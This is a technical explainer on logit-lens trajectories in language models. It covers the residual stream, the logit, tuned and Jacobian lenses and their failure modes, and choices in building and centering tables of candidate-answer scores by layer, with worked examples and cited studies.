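# Logit-lens trajectories: tracing how language models form answers across layers, and centering the scores

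## What the logit lens reads inside a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 96 in GPT-3). The model turns its internal numbers into scores only after the last layer. The logit lens computes such scores from the earlier layers as well. For a question with a few possible answers, it gives each answer one score per layer. An answer's series of scores is its trajectory, and researchers use trajectories to find the layer where an answer pulls ahead and whether a different answer led before it.

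### From text to scores

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Rare words are split into several tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives the example of "photoperiodism", in which "photo" may be one token. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, a step called embedding. The vector stays the same length from the first layer to the last, with 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest.

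Each layer has two parts. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that after $\ell$ layers the vector at a given position is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

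where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of layer $k$'s attention block and MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel: the layers do the computing, and the stream only carries what they have added. An addition stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Every token position has its own stream, and the one at the last position yields the next token.

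Two more steps turn the final vector $h_L$ into scores. Normalization brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a factor learned in training. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned constant to each; many newer models skip this.) Then comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L).$$

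The entry of $z$ that belongs to a token is its logit, a raw score that is high when the normalized vector points the same way as that token's row. The softmax turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They sum to 28.5, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Many analyses instead use the log-probability, the natural logarithm of $p_i$, which equals the logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens. Here that quantity is 3.35, so the log-probabilities are −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, and the gaps between tokens stay the same. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so a score at one layer is meaningful only relative to the other scores at that layer.

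### The formula

The logit lens applies the last two steps to the vector from an earlier layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens needs no training and does not change the model. Every trajectory ends with the model's real output scores, which the lens gives at $\ell = L$. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), a method for correcting false answers, applies the lens at every depth, starting from the embedding, and converts each of the $L+1$ readings to log-probabilities with a softmax.

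What such a reading amounts to is easiest to see from a derivation that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out. The final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add, so the model's real output is

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big).$$

The lens sets the sum inside the brackets to zero. A reading at layer 6 of a 12-layer model is the output the model would give if layers 7 to 12 added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls these scores "pseudo-logits", which is a good term because the later layers always add something in normal use.

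Because the stream is a sum, one can also apply the unembedding to a single layer's addition instead of the whole vector. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direct logit attribution and recommends it for finding the components that wrote the answer into the stream, whereas the lens shows only the depth at which the answer becomes visible. The contributions add up exactly only if one holds the normalization's scale factor fixed, since that factor depends on the whole vector.

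### The 2020 post on GPT-2

These readings may not make sense. The vector from layer 20 has the right number of dimensions for the unembedding, but it could hold information in a form that only layer 21 can use.

In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-2 and posted the plots. This version normalized the vectors but left out the learned factors, a small departure from the formula above. The main plot was a grid whose columns were successive tokens from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and whose rows were layers of the largest GPT-2, which has 48. Each cell showed the top-scoring token at that layer, with a color for its logit. A second plot showed how the model's final top token ranked among all 50,257 tokens at each layer. A third used the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare each layer's distribution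 with the final one.

The readings mostly made sense. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes a word that at least fit the grammar. By the middle layers, the model's final top token usually already ranked near the top, and later layers reordered the top few. Trajectories converge on the model's output, which may well be wrong. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, where the abstract has "billion".

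The post offers an argument for why this works, but not a proof. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer, and the lens would then return noise. Two facts about transformers make this unlikely. First, layers add to the vector, so a layer that does nothing leaves it unchanged, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over one big one.

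If that argument is right, the vectors should change gradually from resembling the input token to resembling the output token. In the first plots, however, the input seemed to vanish after a single layer. An addendum, prompted by readers' comments, reported that the jump was much smaller when measured from the input instead of the output. The input token also often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a list of 50,000 tokens.

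Another example shows how much the lens can miss. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" in two consecutive sentences. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position of that prediction, the word reached the top of the lens readings only in the very last layers. The information needed for the prediction was available all along at an earlier position, where the first "plasma" stayed unusually high in the readings.

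nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" with this in mind, and expected the vectors to hold other information that scores over tokens do not reveal. Elhage and colleagues later gave a reason to think so. In their analysis the embedding and unembedding interact mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. There is evidence of surplus in the readings too: *What do your logits know?* cites work in which lens readings contained facts that the model had instructions not to reveal.

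So a low score at a middle layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the answer there. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite even the token that scores highest at layer 10. Barez and colleagues add that the lens is correlational, meaning it recovers information from a vector without testing whether the model uses it.

All this also assumes a single running sum, which some recent designs no longer have. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the Kimi Team's Attention Residuals, in which the input to each layer is a weighted mix of the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that depend on those outputs. The language model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant that keeps ordinary sums within blocks of eight layers (counting attention and MLP parts separately) and mixes across blocks. Hyper-Connections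 run several residual streams side by side and mix them, but most interpretability methods assume one stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the lens to each stream separately, then switches streams off one at a time to see which matter. For models like these, an analyst has to specify which vector the lens is applied to before interpreting a trajectory.

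### Apple or Google

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The two answers of interest are "Apple", which is true, and "Google", which repeats the prompt's claim. The team applied the lens at the last position after each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, recorded both answers' logits, and averaged them over 10,000 prompts of the same form.

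Both trajectories rise throughout, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. They stay close up to the fifth layer. After that, the false answer, "Google", is ahead of the true one, "Apple", and its lead grows with depth until it wins in 96% of the prompts. (One sentence in the paper has the two tokens swapped.) The difference between the two trajectories determines which answer the model prefers, so someone who plotted only "Apple" would see a steady rise and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was moving toward the true answer.

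Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the data. GPT-2 was supposed to complete every prompt correctly when the "Redefine" sentence was absent, but it did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled these prompts with the set that Ortu and colleagues had made for Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, and filtered the pool separately for each model. That left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2, and the main results held. In Pythia, the logits change little before about layer 17 and rise mostly after it.

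### Tables and their rank

The two trajectories form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each layer. A multiple-choice question with four options gives four rows. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) collects such scores and sorts each column to rank the options from 1 to 4 at every layer. Rank here means an option's place in that order, which is different from the rank of the whole table in linear algebra, which the later steps depend on.

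A table has rank one when every column is a multiple of one pattern. Here is an invented case with three answers, where each score is the distance from the average of the three at that layer:

| Answer | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Apple | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Nokia | −1.5 | −3 | −6 |

The columns are the pattern (2, 1, −3) multiplied by 0.5, 1 and 2, so one pattern and one multiplier per layer reproduce the whole table. Ranade describes this case as one where all layers have the same pattern of scores across the answers and differ only in its strength and sign. A negative multiplier would reverse the order of the answers, but the table would still have rank one.

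If the last column were 2, 4, −6 instead, "Apple" would have overtaken "Google" while "Nokia" was still last. No multiplier turns (2, 1, −3) into (2, 4, −6), so the table would need a second pattern, and its rank would be two. With three or more answers, a table of real scores will hardly ever have a rank of exactly one, so analysts use a smooth count of patterns called the effective dimension.

In the iPhone prompts, both logits rise from under 1 to about 15, whichever answer ends up scoring higher. This shared rise is enough to make the uncentered table close to rank one, so the raw scores are the wrong thing to measure. The rise has to be removed first, as in the invented table, where scores were measured from the average.

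The analyst first chooses a lens, since the logit lens fails on some models and trained alternatives exist. The next step is to build the table of scores, center it and measure its rank. The analyst then interprets the results, for instance by identifying the layer at which an answer began to score highest. Finally, the analyst tests that interpretation on the model itself by changing its internal vectors and checking whether the output changes as the trajectory suggests.

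## Choosing a lens: logit, tuned or Jacobian

Logit-lens scores make sense only if the earlier layers share the final layer's coordinates, so that the direction that stands for "Apple" in the final layer also stands for it in earlier ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the architecture does not guarantee this, since only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

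The logit lens can mislead when later layers change the coordinates, as an invented example shows. Suppose the vectors have two entries and there is no normalization. The unembedding row for "Apple" is (1, 0), the row for "Google" is (0, 1), and the layers after layer 6 only swap the two entries. A vector (1, 3) at layer 6 becomes (3, 1) at the end, so the model answers "Apple" with a logit of 3, against 1 for "Google". The logit lens at layer 6 gives "Google" 3 and "Apple" 1. The trajectories cross, and an analyst would report that the model first leaned toward "Google" and then changed course, even though only the coordinates changed.

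### How the logit lens fails

nostalgebraist's argument from 2020 was that training makes such rearrangements unlikely, and on GPT-2 the readings mostly bear it out. Other models do worse. On BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and on OPT 125M, a small one from Meta, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens often put the input token on top instead of any plausible next word. GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, had already given nostalgebraist trouble in 2021. The remedy tried then was to run each vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding. Even with that help, the readings of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a passage of technical prose made no sense before layer 21.

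A bias toward certain tokens is harder to notice than nonsense, because each reading can look reasonable on its own. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged every token's probability over a large sample of text, once with the lens at a given layer and once with the model's actual output. An early reading may well be vaguer than the output at any one position, but over millions of positions an unbiased lens should give a common word such as "the" the same average probability as the output does.

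In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the model's average token probabilities and the lens's was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives the tokens the model favors about a sixteenth of their usual probability and spreads the rest over tokens the model rarely produces. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in size but share the same training data, differ by 0.0068 bits on this measure.

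Belrose and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat a logit-lens trajectory as a belief that shifts with new evidence, because the lens is biased. Someone who knew the bias could bet against the lens at layer 10 and make money on average, which should be impossible if its readings were rational beliefs. The bias also adds a separate offset to each candidate answer's score at each layer. If the lens scores "Google" highly at layer 8 on every text, then a lead for "Google" at layer 8 on the iPhone prompts is not evidence about those prompts. Subtracting the candidates' mean score does not remove these offsets, because they differ between tokens. Scoring the same candidates on unrelated text would at least reveal them.

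Part of the trouble comes from "rogue dimensions", a few entries of the vector that vary far more than all the others. They occur only at some depths. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them, and from there on they dominate the covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Normalization makes the problem worse because it divides the whole vector by its overall size, so a couple of huge entries shrink all the others before the unembedding is applied.

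After Belrose and colleagues removed those two entries, they could see that the covariance drifts gradually with depth. The further apart two layers are, the less similar their covariances are. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses to read every layer.

### The tuned lens

If the later layers' additions are far from zero on average, the logit lens's zero is a poor stand-in for them, and a constant vector $b_\ell$ learned for each layer is a better one:

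$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

A constant cannot undo a change of coordinates, however. For that, Belrose and colleagues add a matrix $A_\ell$, which gives the tuned lens:

$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. In the invented example, the right matrix $A_6$ swaps the two entries, so the lens correctly puts "Apple" ahead at layer 6.

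Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the model and its unembedding stay fixed. For the smallest GPT-2, that is about 590,000 parameters per layer, compared with 38.6 million for a separate unembedding at each layer. Belrose and colleagues also tried training separate unembeddings and found that they needed more training and often made worse predictions.

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution $p_\ell$, averaged over ordinary text:

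$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_{\ell,i}(x)}\Big].$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word. If the model wrongly predicts "million", the lens should also end at "million". A map trained to predict the actual next word could improve its predictions by learning facts about language that the model had missed.

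Every map starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Training therefore begins close to the logit lens and moves away from it only where that improves the match. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens in total. A full set of maps took under an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The tuned lens does well on the original complaints. Its bias was much smaller than the logit lens's, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, was lower throughout. A map trained for one layer also worked on neighboring layers with a modest loss in performance. The loss was larger between layers whose covariances differed more (its rank correlation with covariance similarity was −0.78), which supports the drift explanation. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B,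 a chat model made from it. Performance fell by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, and Belrose and colleagues found no significant difference on conversations.

The tuned lens could still base its predictions on features that the model ignores. To check, the team searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that was important to the lens's output was also important to the model's.

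Two further experiments compared the lenses on multiple-choice questions, where the scores of the answer options form a trajectory across layers. In one, Belrose and colleagues found the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer to each question stopped changing. They compared this depth with how late in training the model had settled on its answer, expecting hard questions to be settled late in both training and the layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks for which they reported it, and stronger than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On a task about whether two questions mean the same, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. An analyst using the logit lens on that task would have concluded that questions learned later in training tended to be settled in earlier layers, the opposite of the tuned lens result.

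In the other experiment, the team added an instruction to give a particular wrong answer to some of the prompts. They then fitted a standard outlier detector to the trajectories of normal prompts and tested whether it flagged the altered ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector separated the normal and altered prompts perfectly with tuned-lens trajectories but scored 0.61 with logit-lens trajectories, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler method that used the full vector from a single middle layer instead of a trajectory did as well or better on most tasks.

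### Answers that appear too early

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. This makes it accurate, but its main weakness is that it can also show an answer before the model has computed it. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to get from the description to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". Training encourages the lens's affine map to turn early hints, such as the fact that a small number comes next, into a guess at the answer. "8" could then score highest at a layer where the model has only worked out "spider".

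In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On a prompt where the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. "Mars" and similar intermediate steps on other prompts appeared at some layers, but ranked below guesses at the output.

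The same team analyzed the components of the tuned lens in the first third of the model. The trained matrix was nearly the identity there, and almost all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. The tuned lens had improved its predictions at those layers by adding the same vector regardless of the text. This can mislead a comparison of candidates, because an early lead in a tuned-lens trajectory may reflect only which candidate is the more common word.

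The tuned lens is also still correlational, as Barez and colleagues point out, just like the logit lens.

Some vectors that the logit lens can't interpret remain uninterpretable with a tuned lens. Vision-language models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector that the language model processes alongside the words. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods could interpret these visual tokens in 15 models. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words for a patch described what was in the picture, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators. The logit lens made 24% of the visual tokens interpretable by this standard, on average over models and layers, and a tuned lens brought no improvement.

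Comparing the patches with a different set of vectors did help. LatentLens stores the vectors that the language model computes for words in about 3 million image captions, then looks up the stored vectors closest to the patch. This made 68% of the visual tokens interpretable. One example suggests why tuning did not help. At an image patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. The logit lens is meant to find next words, and a map trained toward the model's next-word predictions has the same aim, so changing coordinates cannot help if the vector mainly describes what is in the patch. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether their own readings matter to the model's behavior, and similarity to stored captions cannot replace a score for each candidate answer.

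### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens that corrects the coordinates without training on the output. It starts from a question about cause and effect: if the vector at layer $\ell$ changed slightly, how would the final vector change? For a small change $\delta$ at position $t$, the answer at position $t'$ is approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

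The fraction is a Jacobian, a square matrix in which each entry is the derivative of one entry of the final vector with respect to one entry of the earlier vector. Attention carries information only forward through the text, so a change at position $t$ can affect only that position and later ones.

This matrix depends on the prompt. In a question about legs, a push in the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely, and in a question about what spiders eat it would favor "flies". The lens needs what the direction does in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

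$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The idea is that effects peculiar to one kind of question mostly wash out, while the tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point remains. The reading then uses the usual last steps:

$$z_\ell^{\text{Jac}} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. One can also see from the residual stream when that shortcut is reasonable. The final vector at a position is $h_\ell$ plus the later layers' additions, so its derivative with respect to $h_\ell$ at the same position is

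$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_{k,t}+m_{k,t}).$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the vector that reaches the end unchanged. The other term describes how the later layers respond to the vector. For later positions there is no identity term, only effects that attention passes along. The logit lens leaves out all of these effects. Near the output, few layers remain, so the two lenses give nearly the same result.

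In the invented case, the derivative of a swap is the swap itself, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "Apple", as the tuned lens does. The two lenses can disagree in a real model, where no affine map reproduces the later layers exactly. Suppose one entry of the layer-6 vector correlates with the answer "Apple" in the training text, but neither the later layers nor the unembedding uses it. KL training can make the tuned lens put weight on that entry to compensate for the map's other errors. The Jacobian lens gives the entry no weight, because changing it would not raise any answer's score relative to the others in the model.

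For Sonnet 4.5, the team computed $J_\ell$ using the derivative of the second-to-last layer's vector instead of the last layer's. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the released code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If prompts have equal length and every pair of positions counts equally, this changes only the scale of $J_\ell$, which normalization removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where the vectors have unusual statistics. Gurnee and colleagues' qualitative results stayed the same when they counted only effects on the current position, held the attention patterns fixed or used a different number of prompts.

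Most of the compute goes into the derivatives. Each prompt takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as the vector has entries, 768 for the smallest GPT-2. This is done once per model, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication. A thousand prompts may be more than needed, since Petrowitsch and colleagues managed with 300 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens.

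### The three lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts for which they knew what a good reading should contain. In each of six prompt sets, the model must work out an intermediate word that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. The sets covered two-step factual questions, associations, prompts in several languages, order of operations in arithmetic, planned rhymes and typing errors. They counted the word as recovered if a lens ranked it among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then varied $k$ and combined the results into one score per lens, where a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

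The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on the factual questions and the associations, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. In those two sets the next token was a period or a line break, which is what a lens fitted to next-token predictions should produce.

On the "Mars" prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, the logit lens returned mostly noise, while the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content in the layers where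 it works.

This scoring rule gives credit for a word at any layer, so it does not test whether the word appears at the right depth, which is what a trajectory is meant to show. The sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which the team gave to Claude Opus 4.5, is a better test of depth because the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens, all three numbers were absent for about the first third of the layers and then rose together. They separated around layer 71, with 21 reaching the top rank first, 42 following about eight layers later, and 49 reaching it only in the final layers. Intervention experiments pointed to the same depths.

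The ranking of the lenses reverses if the aim is to match the model's output. The tuned lens agreed best with the final next-token distribution at every depth. The Jacobian lens agreed less than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a merit because their lens is meant to show the model's computation rather than predict its output.

The Jacobian lens has a drawback for tracing four answer options. The average behind $J_\ell$ includes effects on all later positions, so a high score means that the vector makes the model more likely to say a word next or later on. In a prompt that leads to a long reply, a candidate could score well because the model is about to discuss and reject it. The logit lens and the tuned lens have their own faults, but their scores concern only the next token.

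### Where in the model the new lens works

In Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens gives informative readings from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers no two of the three lenses agree on the top token, and the readings are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 58 the Jacobian lens recovers intermediate words that the logit lens largely misses. The logit lens catches up from about layer 62, and in the last few layers all three converge on the next token.

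Gurnee and colleagues drew these boundaries from several statistics of the readings. In about the first third of the layers, the scores were not concentrated on particular tokens, and the top token was no more likely to persist from one position to the next than in shuffled text. Both measures then rose together. At the upper end, the lens's top tokens abruptly began to match the model's actual next token.

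All of these statistics come from the lens itself, so its failure to find anything readable in the early layers has two possible explanations. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words yet, or the averaged derivative may fail across so many layers. One experiment that did not use the lens replaced the input vector of a country name with a blend of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's vector moved smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. This suggests that something in the model changes at that depth, but it does not prove that the earlier layers have nothing to read. Until that is known, it would be rash to interpret a candidate's lead in the first third of a Jacobian-lens trajectory. Other models will have other boundaries, and in some the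 transition is more gradual.

### What a single averaged matrix leaves out

Like the logit and tuned lenses, the Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept without a one-token name appears in pieces, if at all. For example, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. The list of tokens also doesn't show how they are related. If a reading contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader can't tell from the list whose legs the model is counting. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether these are noise, concepts without a short name, or content they failed to recognize.

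A derivative is exact only for very small changes, but the Jacobian lens multiplies the entire vector by it. The lens also lacks the constant that a proper linear approximation would include, the counterpart of the tuned lens's $b_\ell$. This is probably one reason it matches the output so poorly. Averaging over contexts also loses information. If a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it in the other half, its average effect is near zero, so it disappears from the lens even if it matters a lot on a given question.

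Ayonrinde and Lindsey have tried to reduce the noise from averaging with a refinement called the J++-lens. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with weights. The weights are chosen to make the lens name known intermediate steps more reliably, such as the heart in a question about the organ that pumps blood. This improves the readings, but the lens now depends on labeled examples of what it should find. Fitting a lens to produce certain words makes their appearance weaker evidence about the model, a problem the Jacobian lens had avoided.

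For tracing a few candidate answers, the logit lens is still a sensible place to start. It scores the next token directly and has no fitted parts that could supply an answer. If its early readings are nonsense or merely repeat the input, a tuned lens is the obvious replacement, though its early leads may be guesses. The Jacobian lens is the best choice when the candidates include an intermediate step towards the answer. Running two lenses on the same questions is worth the extra work to avoid being wrong about a crossing, since the two depth measurements disagreed on some tasks.

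| Lens | What has to hold | Cost | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Earlier layers use the final layer's coordinates, and the later layers' average additions matter little | No training or fitting | A first look; the later layers; models such as GPT-2 on which early readings make sense |
| Tuned | One affine map per layer, fitted to final outputs on ordinary text, also fits the question at hand | About 66 million training tokens; under an hour on eight graphics processors in the 2023 tests | Following the predicted output on models where the logit lens fails; poor at showing when the model computed it |
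| Jacobian | The average first-order effect of a vector is a fair guide to its role in this prompt | One forward pass and one backward pass per vector entry, for each of several hundred to a thousand prompts | Intermediate steps with one-token names, from about a third of the depth to shortly before the output |

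## Building the table of candidate scores by layer

### Which answers get a row

After choosing a lens, the analyst has to decide which answers to score. For a multiple-choice question, the candidates are the listed options. For open-ended text, *The Hard Decision Layer* tracked the ten tokens that scored highest for Qwen, an open model, as it solved math word problems. If an analyst picks candidates because they end up with the highest scores, a late rise in those scores partly results from the selection.

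One candidate will usually score highest in the table even if the model would never give any of the answers listed. If a model were about to continue an iPhone prompt with "Nokia", a table with rows for only "Apple" and "Google" would still show one of them ahead at the last layer. Adding up the candidates' probabilities at the output is a quick check for this problem. If they total 2%, the model was unlikely to give any of the answers in the table.

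The same answer can also take several forms. *The Hard Decision Layer* counts only the labels A to D and lists this as a limitation, since a middle layer might favor "b" or "second" instead. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why a model uses words it has been told to avoid, Rana (2026) adds up the probabilities of a word's spellings, with and without capitals and a leading space. Rana multiplies each spelling's probability by the chance that the word ends there, so that "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. Rana does this only for the model's output, while the study's lens readings track the word's first token. An analyst who wants one row for several spellings should add their probabilities at each layer and then take the logarithm, since adding their logits does not give their combined probability.

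### Letters or full answers

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to pose a multiple-choice question. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores the text of each answer separately as a continuation. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the model scores the letters. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the model scores their text.

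Letters are convenient because each is a single token, so one run of the model scores them all. But a letter's trajectory shows when the model picks a label, which may be well after it has worked out the answer. Some models also choose letters by position. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, scored the same questions in the letter and cloze formats on eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. One of their datasets, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with a made-up one and lists the correct one first. The smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, scored 97.5% in that order, 0.5% with the order reversed and 47.6% in the cloze format. It picked "A" almost every time in both orders, so a table of its letter scores would mostly show its preference for "A".

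Larger models do better with letters than smaller ones do. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, four of the eight models scored higher with letters than with cloze, while three others scored at chance with letters. Qian and colleagues also prefer cloze for small models and find that letters become more competitive as models grow.

Averaging over different orders of the options balances out the position habit, but it doesn't make the lettered and cloze formats equivalent. Abbas and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they stored the models' numbers with fewer bits. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, 4-bit storage raised accuracy by 9.8 points under one cloze rule and lowered it by 13.6 points in the lettered format. Across all their comparisons, the accuracy changes in the two formats had a correlation of 0.10, when it could have been about 0.77 if noise were the only source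 of disagreement. After they averaged the lettered scores over every rotation of the options, the correlation was still only 0.13. These results are for the models' outputs, and there is no reason to expect closer agreement at earlier layers.

Even the type of label can affect scores in the table's middle layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* tried letters, Arabic numerals and Roman numerals on 100 questions with a 36-layer Qwen model. At layer 25, the top-scoring label was correct for 70% of the questions with letters, 73% with Arabic numerals and 57% with Roman numerals. At the output, the figures were 72%, 75% and 77%.

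### Which position to read

The vector at each position predicts the next token, so an answer's score comes from the position just before the answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* ends its prompts with "The correct option is: (" and reads the vector at the parenthesis, because the next token should be a bare letter.

If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the analyst has to decide how to handle the space before the answer letter. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two options on 15 models: putting the space in the prompt and scoring the bare letter, or leaving it out and scoring the letter together with its space. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, every model was more accurate with the second option, and the top-ranked model changed. On another test, the difference for Qwen 2.5 72B was over 11 points. Reading at the colon and scoring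 the bare letter would be worse than either option, since the table would then follow a token that rarely comes next.

Scoring only the first token of each option fails when the options are numerals. Llama 3.1 splits a space followed by "1" into two tokens, so at the colon all the numbered options begin with the same space token, and their rows in the table would be identical.

Prompts for chat models need markers around each turn, and the position to read is the one that predicts the first token of the reply. Rana left these markers out of the first version of the study and later reran all the experiments to correct this and other errors.

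### Logits, log-probabilities or ranks

For single-token candidates at one position, logits and log-probabilities give the same gaps between candidates within a layer. Log-probabilities also show how the candidates compare with the rest of the vocabulary. A softmax over the candidates alone loses that information, because their probabilities always add up to 100%.

A third choice is to keep only the ranks, as *The Hard Decision Layer* does. Ranks are easy to average over many questions because no question with unusually large logits can dominate. But they discard the size of every gap, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 look the same. Qian and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy, which doesn't improve as the correct answer's probability steadily rises until that answer overtakes the others. A sudden change in rank can therefore come from a gradual change in the scores. Ranks also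 remove the shared rise from the table, since the ranks of four options average 2.5 at every layer.

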